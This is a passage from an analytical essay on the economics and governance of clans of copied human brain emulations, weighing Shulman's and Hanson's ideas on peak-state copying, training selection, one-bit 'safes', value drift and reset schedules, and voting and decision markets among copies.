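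The studies Shulman cites on variation in performance mostly concern people performing worse than normal. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks. Those limited to six hours or less ended up with deficits as large as those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, and seemed largely unaware of how much they had declined. In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (2006), Barger and colleagues surveyed American medical interns every month. In months with five or more shifts of at least 24 hours, the interns' odds of reporting a serious error caused by fatigue were about seven times as high as in months with no such shifts.

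These are large effects, but a clan could avoid them without deleting anyone by letting its workers sleep. Peak-state copying should therefore be compared with a worker on a twelve-hour day, whose schedule already includes rest, not with an exhausted intern. The hospital study does suggest that freshness is worth more than its effect on average output in jobs such as surgery, where working 5 percent slower in the fourth hour does little harm but a single lapse of attention may kill a patient.

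Studies of smaller changes within a normal day have found smaller effects. Henning and colleagues (1997), in *Frequent Short Rest Breaks from Computer Work*, prompted computer operators at two workplaces to take extra short breaks. Productivity improved at the smaller workplace when the breaks included stretching, but did not improve at the larger one. Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016), in *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, studied national tests that Danish schoolchildren took at different times of day. Scores fell by about 1 percent of a standard deviation with each later hour, so moving a test from eight in the morning to two in the afternoon would make a difference too small for a teacher to notice in any one child.

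The best state may not be the most rested one either. Maya Eden, then a World Bank economist, modeled a working week in which restfulness declines from day to day while memory of the work improves. She fitted the model to daily changes in electricity use per worker. It predicts that more vacation relative to working days lowers output, but that a week of two or three working days followed by one day off could make people better off. Electricity use is an indirect measure of how well people work, but if the model is roughly right, Ruth's snapshot from the first morning after a holiday would be rested but out of practice. A clan might do better with one from the second or third morning.

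The severalfold gain that Shulman hoped for would need a much larger effect. A copy that skips sleep and leisure gains a factor of two over a worker on a twelve-hour day. To reach a factor of four, the peak state would have to be about twice as productive as an ordinary rested one, even with no time lost to briefing. Studies of fatigue and time of day show nothing close to that for routine work. Such a difference is more plausible in mathematics or writing, where one good morning can produce as much as a month of ordinary ones. But a good morning there may owe more to finding the right idea than to a state of mind that would help with the next problem. If so, the snapshot would be of little use after the problem was solved. Until someone can run a copy twice from the same state, the size of this effect will be a guess, and Hanson's figure of two or three is better supported.

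### Training a thousand copies and keeping one

Shulman regarded peak-state copying as something like a one-time multiplier on output. He expected more from his educational experiments, in which many copies are taught differently and the best supply the next template. Even if peak-state copying doubled output, a clan that improved its template by 5 percent per generation would surpass that gain after fifteen generations and could keep improving.

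The best of many copies can be much better than the average. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 should be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Not all of this advantage carries over to the next generation, because the copy with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. Suppose different lessons leave lasting differences among the copies with a standard deviation of 10 percent of average output, and luck on the test day adds independent variation of the same size. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 percent, and the highest should be about 46 percent above the average. Only half of that, about 23 percent, is lasting ability.

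Animal breeders face the same loss and can do less about it, because offspring inherit only part of what made the parent good, whereas a copy inherits the whole trained state. The clan could start 25 copies from each of the 1,000 trained states, test them all on different problems and average the results, which would reduce the effect of luck from 10 percent to 2 percent. The winner's lasting gain would then be about 32 percent. Extra copies do not help if the test is a poor sample of the job, because a Ruth who scored highest because her lessons resembled the test would score highest every time.

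A large clan can quickly make up the time spent on this kind of experiment. If each of the 1,000 copies trains for 100 working hours and sleeps as usual, the training takes 200,000 hours of running time, and 25,000 one-hour tests bring the total to 225,000. A 32 percent gain makes up for that after about 700,000 hours of work. A million copies would do that much work in less than an hour. A clan with only a hundred workers would need about 7,000 hours from each, or more than a year and a half of twelve-hour days.

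The 10 percent spread is the assumption that matters most, and nobody knows the real figure. Much of the difference between one lawyer and another comes from talent and upbringing, which all of Ruth's copies share. If different lessons produced a lasting spread of only 2 percent, the best of 1,000 would be about 6 percent better than average.

Larger experiments give diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 copies to a million raises the expected best only from about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean to about 4.9. A clan would gain more by increasing the spread, which may explain why Hanson expects emulations to want low variance in productivity among workers and high variance among trainees. For example, a risky teaching method might lower average output by 5 percent but give a lasting spread of 10 percent, while a safe one has no such loss and a spread of 5 percent. The best of 1,000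 copies would be about 27 percent above the ordinary average under the risky method and 16 percent under the safe one. The risky method would therefore be better for finding one copy to reproduce, even though it would be a bad way to train people in general.

Every generation also makes the template older. Hanson expects most emulations to work at subjective ages of 50 or more, when their productivity peaks, and to become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries as their minds lose flexibility. A clan could avoid some of this aging by teaching a younger snapshot of Ruth only the lessons that had worked. This works only if the lessons caused the improvement. If the winning copy improved because it happened to connect two ideas, the clan would have to keep that copy.

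Shulman argues that superorganisms gain a greater advantage from teaching methods specific to one person than from methods that work on anyone. Rivals can adopt a lesson plan that helps every lawyer as soon as they hear of it, but a plan that suits only Ruth's habits of mind is useless to anyone without a copy of her. Over many generations, her clan would pull further ahead at the work she does.

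Shulman would also experiment on the emulation software, altering it to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. Hanson is less hopeful and expects only a limited set of useful tweaks. Even a very low success rate could be worthwhile. If one alteration in 10,000 raised output by 5 percent, and each took ten hours to test, the clan would need 100,000 hours of testing per success and would recover that time after 2 million hours of work. But some of the other 9,999 copies would be confused or frightened for part of their ten hours. Agreeing to be deleted does not mean agreeing to go mad first, so a clan that respected its members' consent would have to ask for this separately.

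Choosing copies by their test scores may also change what they want. Competitive people might do well on tests, and a clan that selected the top scorer twenty times in a row could end up with a template much more ambitious than the Ruth who volunteered. The clan would have to repeat the loyalty tests it ran on her original snapshot, because the old results would be weak evidence about the twentieth generation.

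### Audits, police work and the one-bit safe

A copy that will soon end can also handle information that nobody would show to a lasting one. Hanson expects emulations to use spurs for private counseling, auditing and law enforcement. Suppose a bank will lend to a manufacturer only if the manufacturer's accounts are sound, but the manufacturer does not want the bank to see its customer list. The bank can send in a spur of its auditor, which reads everything, reports only whether the accounts are sound, and ends on the manufacturer's premises. Police spurs could search private records and report only violations of the law.

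The two sides must agree beforehand on what the spur may report. If the auditor's spur may say only whether the company can repay the loan, and it finds that the company has been emptying its workers' pension fund, it must keep silent or break the agreement. Letting the spur report any crime would solve this problem but make companies less willing to open their books.

In what Hanson calls a *safe*, a spur reports only a single bit, a yes or a no. Suppose one emulation wants to persuade another of something but cannot reveal its reasons. Each puts a spur into a sealed computer. The speaker's spur tells the listener's spur everything, and the two discuss it for as long as the originals agreed. The listener's spur then sends out its one bit, and both spurs end. Hanson writes that this lets one emulation show another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know".

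Ruth might use a safe to settle a lawsuit. Her client has documents showing that it would probably win, but they also contain trade secrets. Her spur shows them to a spur of the opposing lawyer, who answers only whether his client should accept $2 million. If the answer is yes, it comes from someone with the opposing lawyer's own training and loyalty to his client. An outside mediator could also read the documents in confidence, but would remember them afterward and would not be on the opposing lawyer's side.

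The opposing lawyer would need some protection against forged documents. One commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that the listener's spur would allow for the chance of a lie, and would presumably rely more on information it could verify from other sources inside the box. Ruth's safe would therefore need access to public records, and perhaps to the client's own servers. Another commenter suggested turning off the listener's long-term memory instead of deleting a copy, since people seem more comfortable with that. The listener would then leave the safe not knowing what had persuaded him, much as if he had sent a spur.

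One bit can at best halve the number of possibilities an outsider must consider, so a single use reveals very little. But twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among about a million, which would be enough to find the exact figure in a secret bid. The time the spurs take to answer can also reveal information, since a quick no suggests a different secret from a slow one. The owners of a safe would have to limit the number of questions and release every answer after a fixed delay.

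Hanson thinks that rulers could use safes to reassure wary citizens, and that spurs could fill positions of high trust. A government that claimed to have secret evidence for going to war could let spurs of its critics examine the evidence and vote. The critics would still have to trust whoever controlled the computer running their spurs, since that party could change the reported vote or question the spurs before deleting them. The safe would work best on hardware that neither side could tamper with.

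## Keeping copies alike, and what it costs in lost learning

A spur that ends after an hour hardly has time to change. But lawsuits and management jobs need workers who last for months, and over that time two copies of Ruth, the contract lawyer, will develop different memories, skills, beliefs and desires. Only some of these differences threaten a shared goal.

### Four ways to grow apart

Suppose one copy spends a year on shipping disputes and another spends it on divorces, and both want their earnings to go to the children's hospital. Their memories now differ, so each has to spend time explaining what only she knows, but this gives them nothing to fight about. Their skills differ too, which lets the clan take on both kinds of case. But each copy is also harder to replace, so one who has begun to want to live has a better excuse for refusing deletion.

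Differences in belief are more dangerous. Copies who want the same result can usually settle a factual dispute by sharing evidence, but not if a client has sworn one of them to secrecy about it. A change of belief can also make a copy unwilling to be deleted. If Ruth accepts deletion because she agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters, a copy who reads a good reply to Parfit may stop accepting deletion, even though she cares about the hospital as much as before.

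Differences in values threaten the goal directly. The Ruth who handles divorces might come to care more about her clients' children than about the hospital's patients. Indexical values, such as loyalty to "my colleagues", can also set the two copies against each other without any change of disposition, because each copy has different colleagues.

The clan could try to find out whether two copies differ in beliefs or in values by letting both read the same files and talk. If they still disagree afterward, they probably want different things, though they may still differ in beliefs because one distrusts a witness whom the other has met.

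### What a reset throws away

Shulman's remedy is to reset the copies. In his boldest example, a government copies one saved state billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, and replaces each official with a fresh copy after a short period of work, before anyone's politics have time to change. He gives no figure for the length of that period.

A reset removes all four differences. When the firm replaces a copy with Tuesday's Ruth, the clan loses that copy's dislike of the client and everything she has learned about him. She can save some of this by spending her last hour writing notes. If she has discovered that an arbitrator never reads past the tenth page, she can pass that on in one sentence. She would find it much harder to write down how she can tell that a witness is about to change his story, so her successor will have to relearn that through practice.

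Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that such a scheme could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to their different tasks, and these adaptations may be hard to combine in one mind. If the clan keeps only the copy with the best average performance across tasks, that copy may be much worse at each task than the copy best at it. He also doubted that keeping values the same would be easy. He thought Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could store unchanged. But when the parts of a system adapt separately to local conditions, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of effort.

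### When to reset

How much the clan loses depends on how fast copies learn and how fast they drift, and a simple model shows how the two rates interact. Suppose a new copy produces 1 unit of output a day, and practice raises this toward a ceiling. After *t* days its daily output is 1 + *a*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)), where *a* is the most that practice can add and *τ* sets how long the learning takes. After *τ* days the copy has made about 63 percent of the possible gain. Suppose also that drift costs the clan *ct* a day, because a copy who has run for longer puts more of her effort into aims of her own or needs more watching. If every copy lives for *T* days and then gives way to a fresh one, the average daily output is

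1 + *a* − (*aτ*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*)) − *cT*/2.

The third term is the loss from having each new copy relearn the job, and the last term is the average loss from drift. As copies live longer, the relearning loss shrinks and the drift loss grows.

For illustration, let practice add at most half a unit (*a* = 0.5), let *τ* be 30 days, and let *c* be 0.001, so that a copy who has run for 100 days loses the clan a tenth of a unit each day. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. For long lives the exponential is tiny, and the best *T* is close to √(2*aτ*/*c*), or about 173 days (the exact answer is about 171). The clan then gets an average of 1.33 units a day. With daily resets it gets 1.01, because every copy is a beginner. If the clan waited more than about 950 days between resets, its average would fall below what daily resets would give.

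With these numbers, a copy's output after subtracting drift peaks at 1.39 on about day 84. The clan should still keep her for nearly three more months, because her replacement would start again at 1. It should reset her when her net output for the day has fallen to the average for her whole life.

| Drift cost *c* | Best life before a reset | Average output | Average with daily resets |
|---|---|---|---|
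| 0.0001 | 548 days | 1.45 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 171 days | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| 0.005 | 59 days | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 24 days | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | As short as possible | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, *c* is greater than *a*/*τ*, which is about 0.017 here. Practice raises a copy's daily output fastest at the start of her life, by *a*/*τ* for each day she works. If drift takes away more than practice adds even at the start, her net output falls from the first hour, and the shortest possible life is best.

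### Saving what a copy has learned

So far, every new copy in the model has started as the same beginner. The clan could instead take a new snapshot after a copy has learned the job, as it did with the 300 leases. Suppose it lets a copy work for 60 days, by which time her output before counting drift is 1.43. It then saves her, tests her loyalties as it tested the original template's, and starts all later copies from that state. If the testing removes all the drift, daily resets yield 1.43, compared with 1.33 from copies who live for 171 days. Even if it removes none of the drift, they yield 1.37.

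Testing removes drift only if the clan can choose which copy to save. It could train 100 copies for 60 days and pick the one whose values have moved least. This would take 6,000 days of running time, which a clan of a million copies uses in under nine minutes, and the trainees would be doing useful work anyway. Once the new template is in place, the clan gains little by letting copies live longer. If copies start with no drift, the best lifespan is about 39 days and yields 1.44, only about 1 percent more than daily resets.

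Repeating the process is riskier. Suppose the clan saves a new template every 60 days and its tests never catch any drift. The second template is more skilled than the first but has drifted for twice as long, so its net yield is again about 1.37. The third yields about 1.32. Skill approaches its ceiling while drift keeps adding up, so a clan that cannot detect drift should stop updating early. That works only if the job stays the same. Hanson expects jobs to change mid-career for emulations that run slower than about a thousand times human speed, and a clan in a changing trade would have to choose between an outdated template and a less trustworthy one.

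His objection about different tasks requires extending the model slightly. Suppose there are two jobs, and practice at one does not help with the other. A template who spends 60 days on shipping produces 1.43 at it, while one who divides the 60 days equally produces 1.32 at each job. With ten jobs and six days for each, she produces only 1.09. If she forgot nothing, she could reach 1.43 at all ten by training for 600 days, but she would also drift for those 600 days.

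The clan could instead keep ten templates, one for each job. Hanson reached roughly this position in a note added to his Overcoming Bias post. He expected all the workers doing some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. He thought they would find it a little easier to agree on values, but saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. Shulman could answer that the ten templates need not grow further apart. Each is 60 days from the original Ruth, and if the clan resets its workers to these templates every day, the templates will still be 60 days from her when the millionth copy starts. The clan would have to check only ten sets of values, however many copies it ran.

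This answer does less for innovation. Someone who has held the same post for years may notice what no newcomer would, and a clan that resets everybody daily has no such people. The clan could leave 1 copy in 100 running as an explorer and ask her to write down what she finds. But the explorers would be the members most likely to have changed their minds about the hospital, and the clan could acquire their unwritten skills only by making one of them a template. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects innovation to matter greatly to emulations, but less than it does to us, because more of their economic growth would come from adding workers and hardware.

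### How fast people's values change

The best reset time depends heavily on *c*, and the nearest available evidence comes from surveys that asked the same people the same questions over many years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated the importance of nine broad values, such as benevolence, security and power. People's ranks on each value had an average correlation of 0.53 between neighboring surveys and 0.44 between the first and the last, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank relative to the others.

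The correlation was only 0.53 after a year or two, but most of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise in the answers. Surveys three years apart matched almost as well as surveys one year apart, which would be odd if people's values were changing fast enough to explain the shortfall. If the noise is the same every time and real similarity declines at a steady rate, the fall from 0.53 after one year to 0.44 after twelve implies a real decline of about 1.7 percent a year. If drift reduced a copy's output in the same proportion, *c* would be about 0.00005, and the best life in the model would be a little over two years. There is no reason to expect output to track questionnaire answers that closely, but the estimate suggests that ordinary drift alone would not force a clan into daily resets.

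*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) studied people whose commitments more closely resemble those of a clan's members. Researchers had recruited them as children and adolescents in West Germany in 1985, many through the peace movement, and began measuring their values in 1999, when they were about 28. By 2017, when they were about 46, the average weight that the 242 people in the main analysis gave to concern for others had risen from 6.19 to 6.41 on a scale from 0 to 8. Respect for order and tradition had risen from 4.67 to 5.16. These are small changes for 18 years, and concern for others was by far their strongest value at the start.

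Differences between individuals matter more to a clan than the averages do. The researchers estimate that people's rates of change differed with a standard deviation of about 0.17 points every four years. Over 18 years that comes to about three quarters of a point, more than three times the average rise in concern for others. In the Dutch study, Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ordering of the nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of the participants it was 0.47 or lower, and for a few the order had almost reversed. Some of that is noise as well. Even so, a clan that runs a million copies for twelve subjective years, or a little over four days at a thousand times human speed, should expect some of them to end up with quite different priorities.

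The Dutch millennials, the youngest group, also had the least stable values. The median correlation between their two orderings was 0.51, compared with 0.72 for baby boomers. Ruth might therefore make a steadier template at fifty than at twenty-five, which fits Hanson's expectation that most emulations will be old. But she would learn less flexibly, so a clan that chose older templates to slow drift would lose some of the learning it was trying to protect.

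None of these people lived anything like a copy's life. Leijen and colleagues say adults' values change with events such as war and economic crisis, with physical decline, and with personal turning points such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. A working copy may never marry or fall ill, but she might lose a hundred colleagues in an afternoon or find out that she is the one due to end. The surveys also measure broad priorities, so they could miss a copy who valued helping others as much as ever but decided that this particular hospital no longer deserved her help. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two studies, the Dutch and German ones, that follow adults' values through a large part of life.

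### Identical twins who grow apart

Identical twins share their genes and often a home, so researchers can use them to study the effects of different experiences. Asbury, Moran and Plomin (2017), in *Do MZ twins have discordant experiences of friendship?*, collected questionnaires from 497 families with adolescent identical twins and interviewed 97 of the families. In 112 families, or 23 percent, someone described a difference in how the twins got on with other young people, such as one twin having fewer friends or only one being bullied. The families attributed some of these differences to chance.

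*Lifestyle differences between co-twins are associated with decreased similarity* covers up to 257 pairs of Finnish twins, just over half of them identical. The identical pairs were more alike than the fraternal pairs in their proteins, metabolism and a measure of biological aging, but their surroundings were not significantly more alike. Twins who separated from the family home later had more similar surroundings, but the age of separation was not significantly linked to the three bodily measures. *Global metabolic profiling to model biological processes of aging in twins* reports a typical correlation of 0.89 between two twins' metabolic profiles, falling by about 0.0006 a year, or 0.03 over 50 years.

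These studies suggest that bodies with the same genes stay similar for decades even when their lives diverge, but none of them measured values. *Twin Research in the Post-Genomic Era* offers a hypothesis more relevant to a clan. It proposes that twins begin to have different experiences in adolescence and diverge further after leaving home, and that even an event they share may mean different things to each. An experimenter could test this directly with copies by starting 1,000 Ruths from one snapshot, putting half of them through the same bad week, and asking all of them about the hospital every month afterward. The spread of answers within each half would estimate how much divergence comes from chance, and the difference between the halves would show how much one event can change their answers.

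### Cells, tumors and aphids

Shulman compares his superorganisms to multicellular life and social insects, and argues that sacrifice evolves in both when the benefits of cooperation are large enough. Biologists define relatedness as the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent. Selection favors a gene for self-sacrifice when the benefit to relatives, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the loss to the individual making the sacrifice. If a cell gives up one descendant so that its neighbors can have 1.2 more, the gene spreads when relatedness is 1 but not when it is one half. As *Multicellularity in animals* explains, the cells of a clonal group all carry the same genes, so their interests coincide completely.

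Mutation gradually spoils this harmony. In a cancer, mutations let one lineage of cells multiply at the expense of the rest of the body. Most animals begin each generation from a single cell, which makes the new body's cells identical again, much as starting a clan from one saved state makes its members identical. *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites* describes fungal mutants that share in the benefits of a colony without contributing to its upkeep. In experiments, these mutants spread when relatedness is low but not when it is high.

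Other evidence makes the single-cell stage look less essential. Hydras can reproduce by budding and some flatworms by splitting (*Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*). *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared organisms from several separate origins of multicellular life and found that those that always pass through a single cell had no more cells or cell types than those that reproduce by splitting. Organisms that set aside their reproductive cells early in development did have more cell types, though not more cells. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* offers another explanation for the single-cell stage, which is that releasing one cell at a time keeps the parent as large as possible. Resets may still be a good idea for a clan, but biology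 supports them less than their resemblance to the single-cell stage suggests.

The resemblance also has limits that matter to a clan, and one of them favors emulations. A cancer cell is dangerous because it can divide, whereas a copy who comes to hate the hospital remains a single copy unless she gets control of spare hardware. A clan can also return to exactly the same file as often as it likes, while an animal passes on whatever mutations its reproductive cells have picked up. A clan loses part of this protection if it makes its best worker the next template, because all later copies inherit everything that worker has become, good or bad. Those copies will agree with one another but may disagree with the Ruth who volunteered.

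The other difference favors cells, which can specialize while keeping the same basic instructions. A nerve cell and a liver cell do different jobs but carry nearly the same genome. An emulated brain has no separate set of instructions for its values. Ruth's skill with witnesses and her devotion to the hospital are presumably both spread through the same connections between neurons. If so, a clan cannot keep the values fixed while the skills change, and must either reset both or test for drift.

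Aphids are a better comparison than ants because they can reproduce without mating, and the young are nearly genetic copies of their mother. *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* reports that only about 1 percent of aphid species are social, whereas most should have sterile soldiers if identical genes were enough for self-sacrifice. Still, aphids seem to have become social fairly easily, with at least 17 separate origins, compared with one for ants and one to four for termites. Identical genes may therefore make self-sacrifice easier to evolve, but the sacrifice must also bring enough benefit.

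Soldiers can be very useful to an aphid colony. *Functional Morphology and Defensive Behavior in a Social Aphid* describes how *Pseudoregma bambucicola* soldiers crush the eggs of a predatory fly with the horns on their heads, and how a single soldier can lift a newly hatched larva and drop off the plant with it. But soldiers may also take a lot of resources to produce, and *Positive geographic correlation between soldiers’ weapon size and defensive prowess* suggests that colonies have less reason to put resources into them where predators are few. The paper also notes that a colony of another species, *Ceratovacuna japonica*, contains several clones, so its members are not all copies of one another. A clan of emulations that took in another clan's copies would be mixed in the same way.

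All this agrees with Shulman's claim that the strength of the pressure depends on the benefits of cooperation. It counts against the simpler argument that copies will sacrifice themselves because they are copies. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* reports that in some species risky duties fall to the youngest aphids, which have the least reproductive value (the fewest expected future offspring). A clan would have a similar reason to sacrifice its newest copies first, because an hour-old Ruth has learned almost nothing that the clan cannot replace.

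### Merging memories back together

If two copies could combine what they had learned, much of the conflict between resetting and learning would disappear. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine merging two minds through links between their brains that resemble the links inside one brain, so that whatever one mind can consciously recall, the other can too. In their example, an economist merges with a physicist and notices a connection between the two fields that neither could have seen alone. The two could have found it by talking only if one of them had already known which part of his knowledge to explain.

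In living people, the obstacle to merging minds is the number of connections. About 200 to 250 million nerve fibers join the two halves of a human brain, and Sotala and Valpola think a merger would need at least millions. They describe an implant with 96 electrodes that let a patient control a robotic hand by thought, and cochlear implants generally use 16 to 22. Emulations would not need surgery, since the links would be software. When surgeons cut the fibers between the two halves of a brain, the patient has two separate streams of attention, and Sotala and Valpola expect that linking two brains would produce one mind with one focus of attention. But if the shipping Ruth and the divorce Ruth joined through a simple link and then separated, each might again know only her own half of the knowledge.

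Sotala and Valpola propose giving each mind lasting access to everything through a shared memory, made by combining the changes that each mind's experience has produced in its synapses. This would be easier for copies than for an economist and a physicist, because two Ruths who started from one snapshot have matching synapses. A technician could list what has changed in each since then and apply both lists to the snapshot. Suppose that each copy alters a random 1 percent of her synapses in a month. With two copies, only 1 in 100 of the synapses that one has changed will also have changed in the other. With a thousand copies, the average synapse will have changed in ten of them, and somebody would have to decide its new strength.

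Real changes would not be random, and two copies who both studied contracts might change many of the same synapses in incompatible ways. A memory also depends on many synapses working together, so adding one copy's changes to another's could damage both. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they skip many practical details that only experiments can settle. If people still understand brains as poorly as Hanson expects, nobody could merge two copies' synapses reliably. He does think emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This would be easiest for close copies, and might let a clan notice that a member had changed its mind without merging anyone.

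If merging worked, it would answer Hanson's objection about specialists, because one template could hold what many specialists had learned. It would also ease a copy's fear of deletion. On Parfit's view, a copy of Ruth deleted at five o'clock loses her afternoon because nobody continues it. If the next template remembered that afternoon, she would have a successor.

Merging memories would not remove drift. When the clan merges the memories of the Ruth who came to loathe her client, the template may come to loathe him too, since it now remembers everything he did. Small changes could also add up. If each of 100 copies had moved one step away from Ruth's values in a random direction, adding their changes together would move the template about ten steps. Averaging them would move it only a tenth of a step, but would dilute what each copy had learned to a hundredth.

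Sotala and Valpola suggest that merging could bring people's individual desires into line with their common goal, and so prevent members of a group from leaving the work to others. A clan could merge copies instead of resetting them. Two Ruths who had begun to want different things would want the same thing again after merging. But that might be a compromise between their two views, and it wouldn't necessarily match the values they had when the firm first started them.

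## Governing a clan of copies

Even if every copy of Ruth, the contract lawyer, wants the same hospital built and resets preserve that goal, somebody still has to decide which cases the clan takes, how many copies it runs and when it replaces the template. The copies will know different things, so they can disagree about these decisions even though they share a goal.

### One aim, different information

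In the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak began to study *teams*, groups whose members want exactly the same result but have different information. He and Roy Radner set out the full theory in 1972. *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow 1982) gives the general problem. The result depends on the members' decisions and on facts that nobody knows at the start, although everybody knows how likely the possibilities are. Each member then learns some of the facts. The problem is to choose in advance a rule that tells each member what to decide, given what she learns, so that the expected result is as good as possible.

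Arrow's example of managers who each know only how much they have of one resource fits two Ruths well. Copy A runs a group of researchers and copy B a group of drafters. An hour of research joined to an hour of drafting earns the hospital $100, while an hour of either sold separately earns $30. Each morning each group has between 0 and 100 free hours, with every number equally likely, and only its own manager knows how many. Suppose A has 90 hours and B has 10, and both devote every hour to the joint work. Eighty of A's hours go to waste and the hospital gets $1,000. If A had known how many hours B had, she would have sold those 80 hours, and the hospital would have had $3,400.

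| What the two copies do | Hospital's average income per day |
|---|---|
| Both sell every hour separately | $3,000 |
| Both commit every hour to joint work | $3,333 |
| Each commits up to 40 hours and sells the rest | $3,693 |
| Each tells the other her hours, and both commit the smaller number | $4,333 |

Arrow proves that without communication the best rule is a common ceiling, as in the third row. Raising the ceiling by an hour brings in $100 if both groups have that hour to spare, and costs $30 for each group that has it. If *q* is the chance that a group has the hour, the expected gain is 100*q*² and the expected cost is 60*q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.6, which puts the ceiling at 40 hours.

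Hanson remarks that perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination, and the second row is an example. The two Ruths agree completely, yet by committing everything they lose the hospital $1,000 a day compared with the last row. Even if they already used the best ceiling, a message between them would be worth $640 a day. Two copies would need only a few seconds for this, but if each of a million copies had to read a five-second message from every other copy, each would spend 58 days reading.

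Thinking alike can also make it harder for copies to coordinate. Suppose a hospital has two claims, worth $100,000 and $80,000, that are about to lapse, and each of two copies has time to file only one. If they reason the same way, both will file the larger claim and the hospital will lose the smaller. A rule agreed beforehand, such as that the copy with the lower serial number takes the larger claim, would let them file both claims without communicating.

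Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, modeled how much communication a manager needs to divide a scarce resource among many enterprises. The manager announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the amount it would want at that price. This single exchange does as well as having every enterprise send the manager full details of its production. It does nearly as well as giving everyone all the information, and the percentage loss shrinks toward zero as the number of enterprises grows. The result depends on a particular form of production function and on the enterprises' circumstances varying independently. If those conditions roughly held, a clan with a thousand branches could share out its hardware with very little communication. Independence would fail if all the branches made the same mistake about next year's demand.

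Groves and Radner set incentives aside and treated managers as computers programmed by an engineer. They found that the team's best decisions differ from those that would earn each enterprise the most profit at a common price. This seems to support Shulman, since devoted copies could follow the team's rules without payment. But Groves and Radner also report that one of them had found payment schemes, with prices that vary with the quantity delivered, under which self-interested managers would follow the same rules. Where such a scheme works, shared values save the clan only the cost of running it, and both kinds of manager still have to communicate.

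### Ways of deciding

A clan could settle disputes by running a saved copy of the person it started from. Suppose the clan began with a copy of Ruth saved on Tuesday, and its shipping and divorce branches now want the same thousand servers. An operator could start that copy, let both branches brief her, record her ruling and end her. She belongs to neither branch, and both remember being her, so the losing branch has some reason to accept the result. Each hearing would start from the same saved copy, so the clan could hold twenty, change the order of the speakers and check whether the rulings agree. But she knows nothing that has happened since Tuesday, so she depends on what the branches tell her. A branch that could start her privately might rehearse its case a hundred times and bring the most successful version to the official hearing. She is also unlikely to rule well on a question that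 takes years of experience to understand.

Hanson considers strong central rulers more feasible among emulations than among people, partly because a leader who runs faster than everyone else would be better informed. A Ruth running at a thousand times the workers' speed could read a million five-second reports in 83 minutes of their time. She would use as much hardware as a thousand workers, or 0.1 percent of a clan of a million. But she would live through 2.7 years for each of their days. If she asked a worker to spend an hour checking something, she would wait six weeks for the answer. After about 110 of the workers' days she would have lived three centuries, and Hanson expects minds that old to be too inflexible to compete. Her values could drift a long way within one of the workers' weeks. The clan could replace her every hour of the workers' time, but each new ruler would have to learn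 the job.

Voting would spread power more widely, but a clan can easily add voters. A reader's comment under *ideal governance for companies countries and more* points out that one-man-one-vote systems have relied on new voters being slow and expensive to add. If 1,000 copies of Ruth split 600 to 400 against opening a second hospital, the minority can win by running 201 more copies of its own members during the poll. The majority can do the same, so the side that can rent more hardware wins. Devotion doesn't prevent this, because a copy who is sure that the second hospital would save lives has an unselfish reason to add voters.

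Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly. He considers voting weighted by speed feasible, though it would need intrusive monitoring. Since running costs are roughly proportional to speed, this would give votes in proportion to hardware. A faction would gain nothing by splitting one fast copy into many slow ones, but it could still gain votes by renting more servers. The clan could instead divide a vote whenever it copied the holder, so a Ruth with one vote and her new copy would have half a vote each. That removes the incentive to make copies for votes, provided that somebody keeps a reliable record of who was copied from whom. But if a branch grew quickly to meet demand, each of its members would have almost no say.

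Votes among copies may carry little information. If 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But 101 copies that start from one saved state and read the same files may all make the same mistakes, and then the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. A clan learns more by polling copies who have seen different things, and more still if they talk before they vote.

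Hanson suggests that competitive clans and cities might commit themselves to *decision markets*, in which speculators predict the results of each option. Suppose the clan is deciding whether to take shipping cases. In one market, traders buy and sell a claim whose payout rises with the amount the hospital receives over five years, and an organizer cancels all the trades if the clan stays out of shipping. A second market trades the same claim, but the organizer cancels those trades if the clan takes shipping cases. The clan takes the option with the higher price. Traders can act on what they know without explaining it to anyone, which suits an organization whose members all know different things.

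Such markets work because people lose money when they trade on bad information. Inside a superorganism this deterrent disappears, since a trade between two Ruths only moves the hospital's money from one account to another. A copy who is confident but wrong can trade as heavily as one who is well informed, and neither minds losing. Outside traders would restore the deterrent, but they would learn the clan's plans. Traders also need a measurable outcome to bet on. The hospital's income is easy to count, but a clan that based its decisions on income might neglect the patients.

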